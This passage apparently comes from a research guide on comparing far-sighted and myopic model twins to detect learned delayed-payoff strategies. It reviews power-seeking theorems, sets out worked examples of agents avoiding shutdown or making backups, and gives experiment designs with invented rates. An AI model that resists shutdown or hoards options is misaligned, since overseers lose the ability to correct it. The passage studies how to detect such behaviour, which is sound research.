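| Risky branch in Samiei and colleagues | −10, +50, −50 | 2 | Two, at 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Upper path, with the rewards above | +2, −20, +200 | 2 | None |

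Comparing only two horizons can hide an effect, as the risky branch shows. Samiei and colleagues calculate that this branch is worth 4.5 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, against 10 for the safe branch. Twins trained at those values should both refuse it, so an investigator would see no effect of the horizon. With twins at 0.5 and 0.9, only the more short-sighted one should take it. The investigator should therefore use at least three horizons and work out the expected pattern before training.

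A steady rise doesn't prove a payoff either, because skill also depends on the horizon. In further experiments by Samiei and colleagues, agents that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava did best with horizons between 32 and 512 steps. In another task, agents had to collect a jackpot before it disappeared, then pick up smaller rewards in four rooms. They did best at about 128 steps. An action possible only late in such a task could become more common up to the best horizon and rarer beyond it, simply because more skilled agents reach the late part more often.

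Training can also hide a real incentive, as it did for most of the simulated bricklayers, so a given run may not show the expected pattern.

### Keeping options open

A far-sighted twin may avoid being shut down, hoard resources or put off irreversible choices. A long horizon can favour these behaviours even when the twin has no particular plan, though they look like steps in one.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They examined which actions would be best under many reward functions, generated by shuffling the rewards among an environment's states. If one action's options include a copy of everything another action offers, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. When only long-run average reward matters, most shuffles favour avoiding a shutdown state that the agent can never leave.

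Suppose an agent can press a shutdown button or walk through a door to nine connected rooms. Each room and the shutdown state has a random reward, and at every step the agent collects the reward of wherever it is. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the door is the better choice in 50% of cases. As γ approaches 1, the agent does best by going to the place with the highest reward and staying there. The shutdown state is the best of the ten places 10% of the time, so the door is better in 90% of cases. The longer horizon therefore favors the door in 40 percentage points more cases, even though nobody designed a payoff for avoiding shutdown.

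Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to trained models. They assumed that a model learns a random goal from among all the goals consistent with its training, then faces a new situation where it can choose whether to avoid shutdown. If the model can reach n suitable states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. More states qualify as γ rises. For example, if the model needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, that state qualifies only if γ is above about 0.82.

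The proof also assumes that the model acts optimally for its goal, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation never leads back to states from training. Its γ describes how the finished model discounts future rewards, and may differ from the γ a developer trained it with.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that results about most shuffles of an agent's values are little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose shutdown, whatever agents with shuffled versions of its values would choose. Thorstad also distinguishes finding power useful from being willing to do anything for it. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it.

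Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering it. But a sophisticated agent might see all these states as much the same, and then we can learn little about its choice by counting them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea, arguing that the theorems are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Few training environments offer anything close to that chance, so the theorems are a weak guide to what a twin will do in one.

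They still show why avoiding shutdown at high γ is poor evidence of a specific scheme. A model trained on many tasks can also learn to keep options open because doing so is occasionally rewarded. Suppose making a backup lowers reward by 0.1, and 5% of tasks later give a reward of 3 for having one. With no discounting, making a backup raises the average return by 0.05, while at γ = 0 it lowers it by 0.1. This habit fits the definition of a delayed-payoff strategy, but the payoff is spread over many different tasks.

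To distinguish this habit of keeping options open from a specific scheme, an investigator can remove one suspected payoff. This should sharply reduce a scheme that depends on that payoff but barely affect a general habit. A model with a specific scheme should also use what it set up, whereas a model that keeps options open will often leave the backup untouched. Thorstad's Dreamland also suggests adding harmless options behind the shutdown button. If the far-sighted twin then avoids the button less, the number of options probably mattered.

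### Reading the results together

The table gives some typical patterns, again with invented rates. "Payoff" here means whatever later consequence the investigator is testing, including a loss. The fifth column shows whether the far-sighted twin learned a similar planted payoff.

| Far-sighted, payoff depends on action | Far-sighted, payoff regardless | Myopic, payoff depends on action | Myopic, payoff regardless | Planted payoff learned | Likely explanation |
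|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 20% | 9% | 7% | Yes | The payoff explains most of the difference |
| 62% | 60% | 9% | 7% | Yes | The horizon matters, but not through this payoff alone |
| 62% | 20% | 58% | 18% | Yes | The payoff also influences the myopic twin |
| 62% | 60% | 61% | 60% | Yes | The action earns immediate reward, or the starting model already had the habit |
| 5% | 55% | 60% | 58% | Yes | A later loss deters the far-sighted twin |
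| 3% | 3% | 2% | 3% | Yes | There is no sign of a strategy as easy to find as the planted one |
| 3% | 3% | 2% | 3% | No | The far-sighted twin learned too little for the test to be informative |

The second pattern needs the most follow-up. Its cause could be another payoff, a habit of keeping options open, or a side effect of changing the horizon. The investigator can test both twins in the same states, add a regularised far-sighted twin, and train the myopic twin for longer.

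The last two patterns have the same rates and differ only in the planted payoff. Heath's short runs, which showed no hacking, belong with the last pattern because there was no evidence that those agents could learn a delayed payoff.

### Which runs to do first on a small budget

Without training any models, the investigator can measure how often the starting model takes the suspected action and how the action affects immediate reward. If the starting model already takes the action in 60% of episodes, or if the action raises immediate reward, the later payoff may not be needed to explain it.

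If the investigator already suspects a particular payoff, the first runs should all be far-sighted, with the payoff dependent on the action in half of them and given regardless of the action in the other half. Because all the runs have the same horizon, the direct effects of a lower γ can't explain a difference between the two groups. Eight runs can be enough if the results separate the groups perfectly.

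If no action is under suspicion, the investigator should first train far-sighted and myopic twins in the unchanged environment and look for differences in their behavior. After finding a suspicious action, the investigator should train far-sighted models with fresh seeds in an environment where the action's payoff is given whether or not the model takes the action.

A planted payoff can go into all of these runs from the start, so it needs no extra runs. It should be in a part of the task where it does not affect the suspected action.

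The myopic runs with the payoff given regardless can usually be done later. In the main example, they changed the estimate only from 42 to 40 points. They matter more when the ordinary myopic twin often takes the action, because they help show whether the payoff has leaked into its training.
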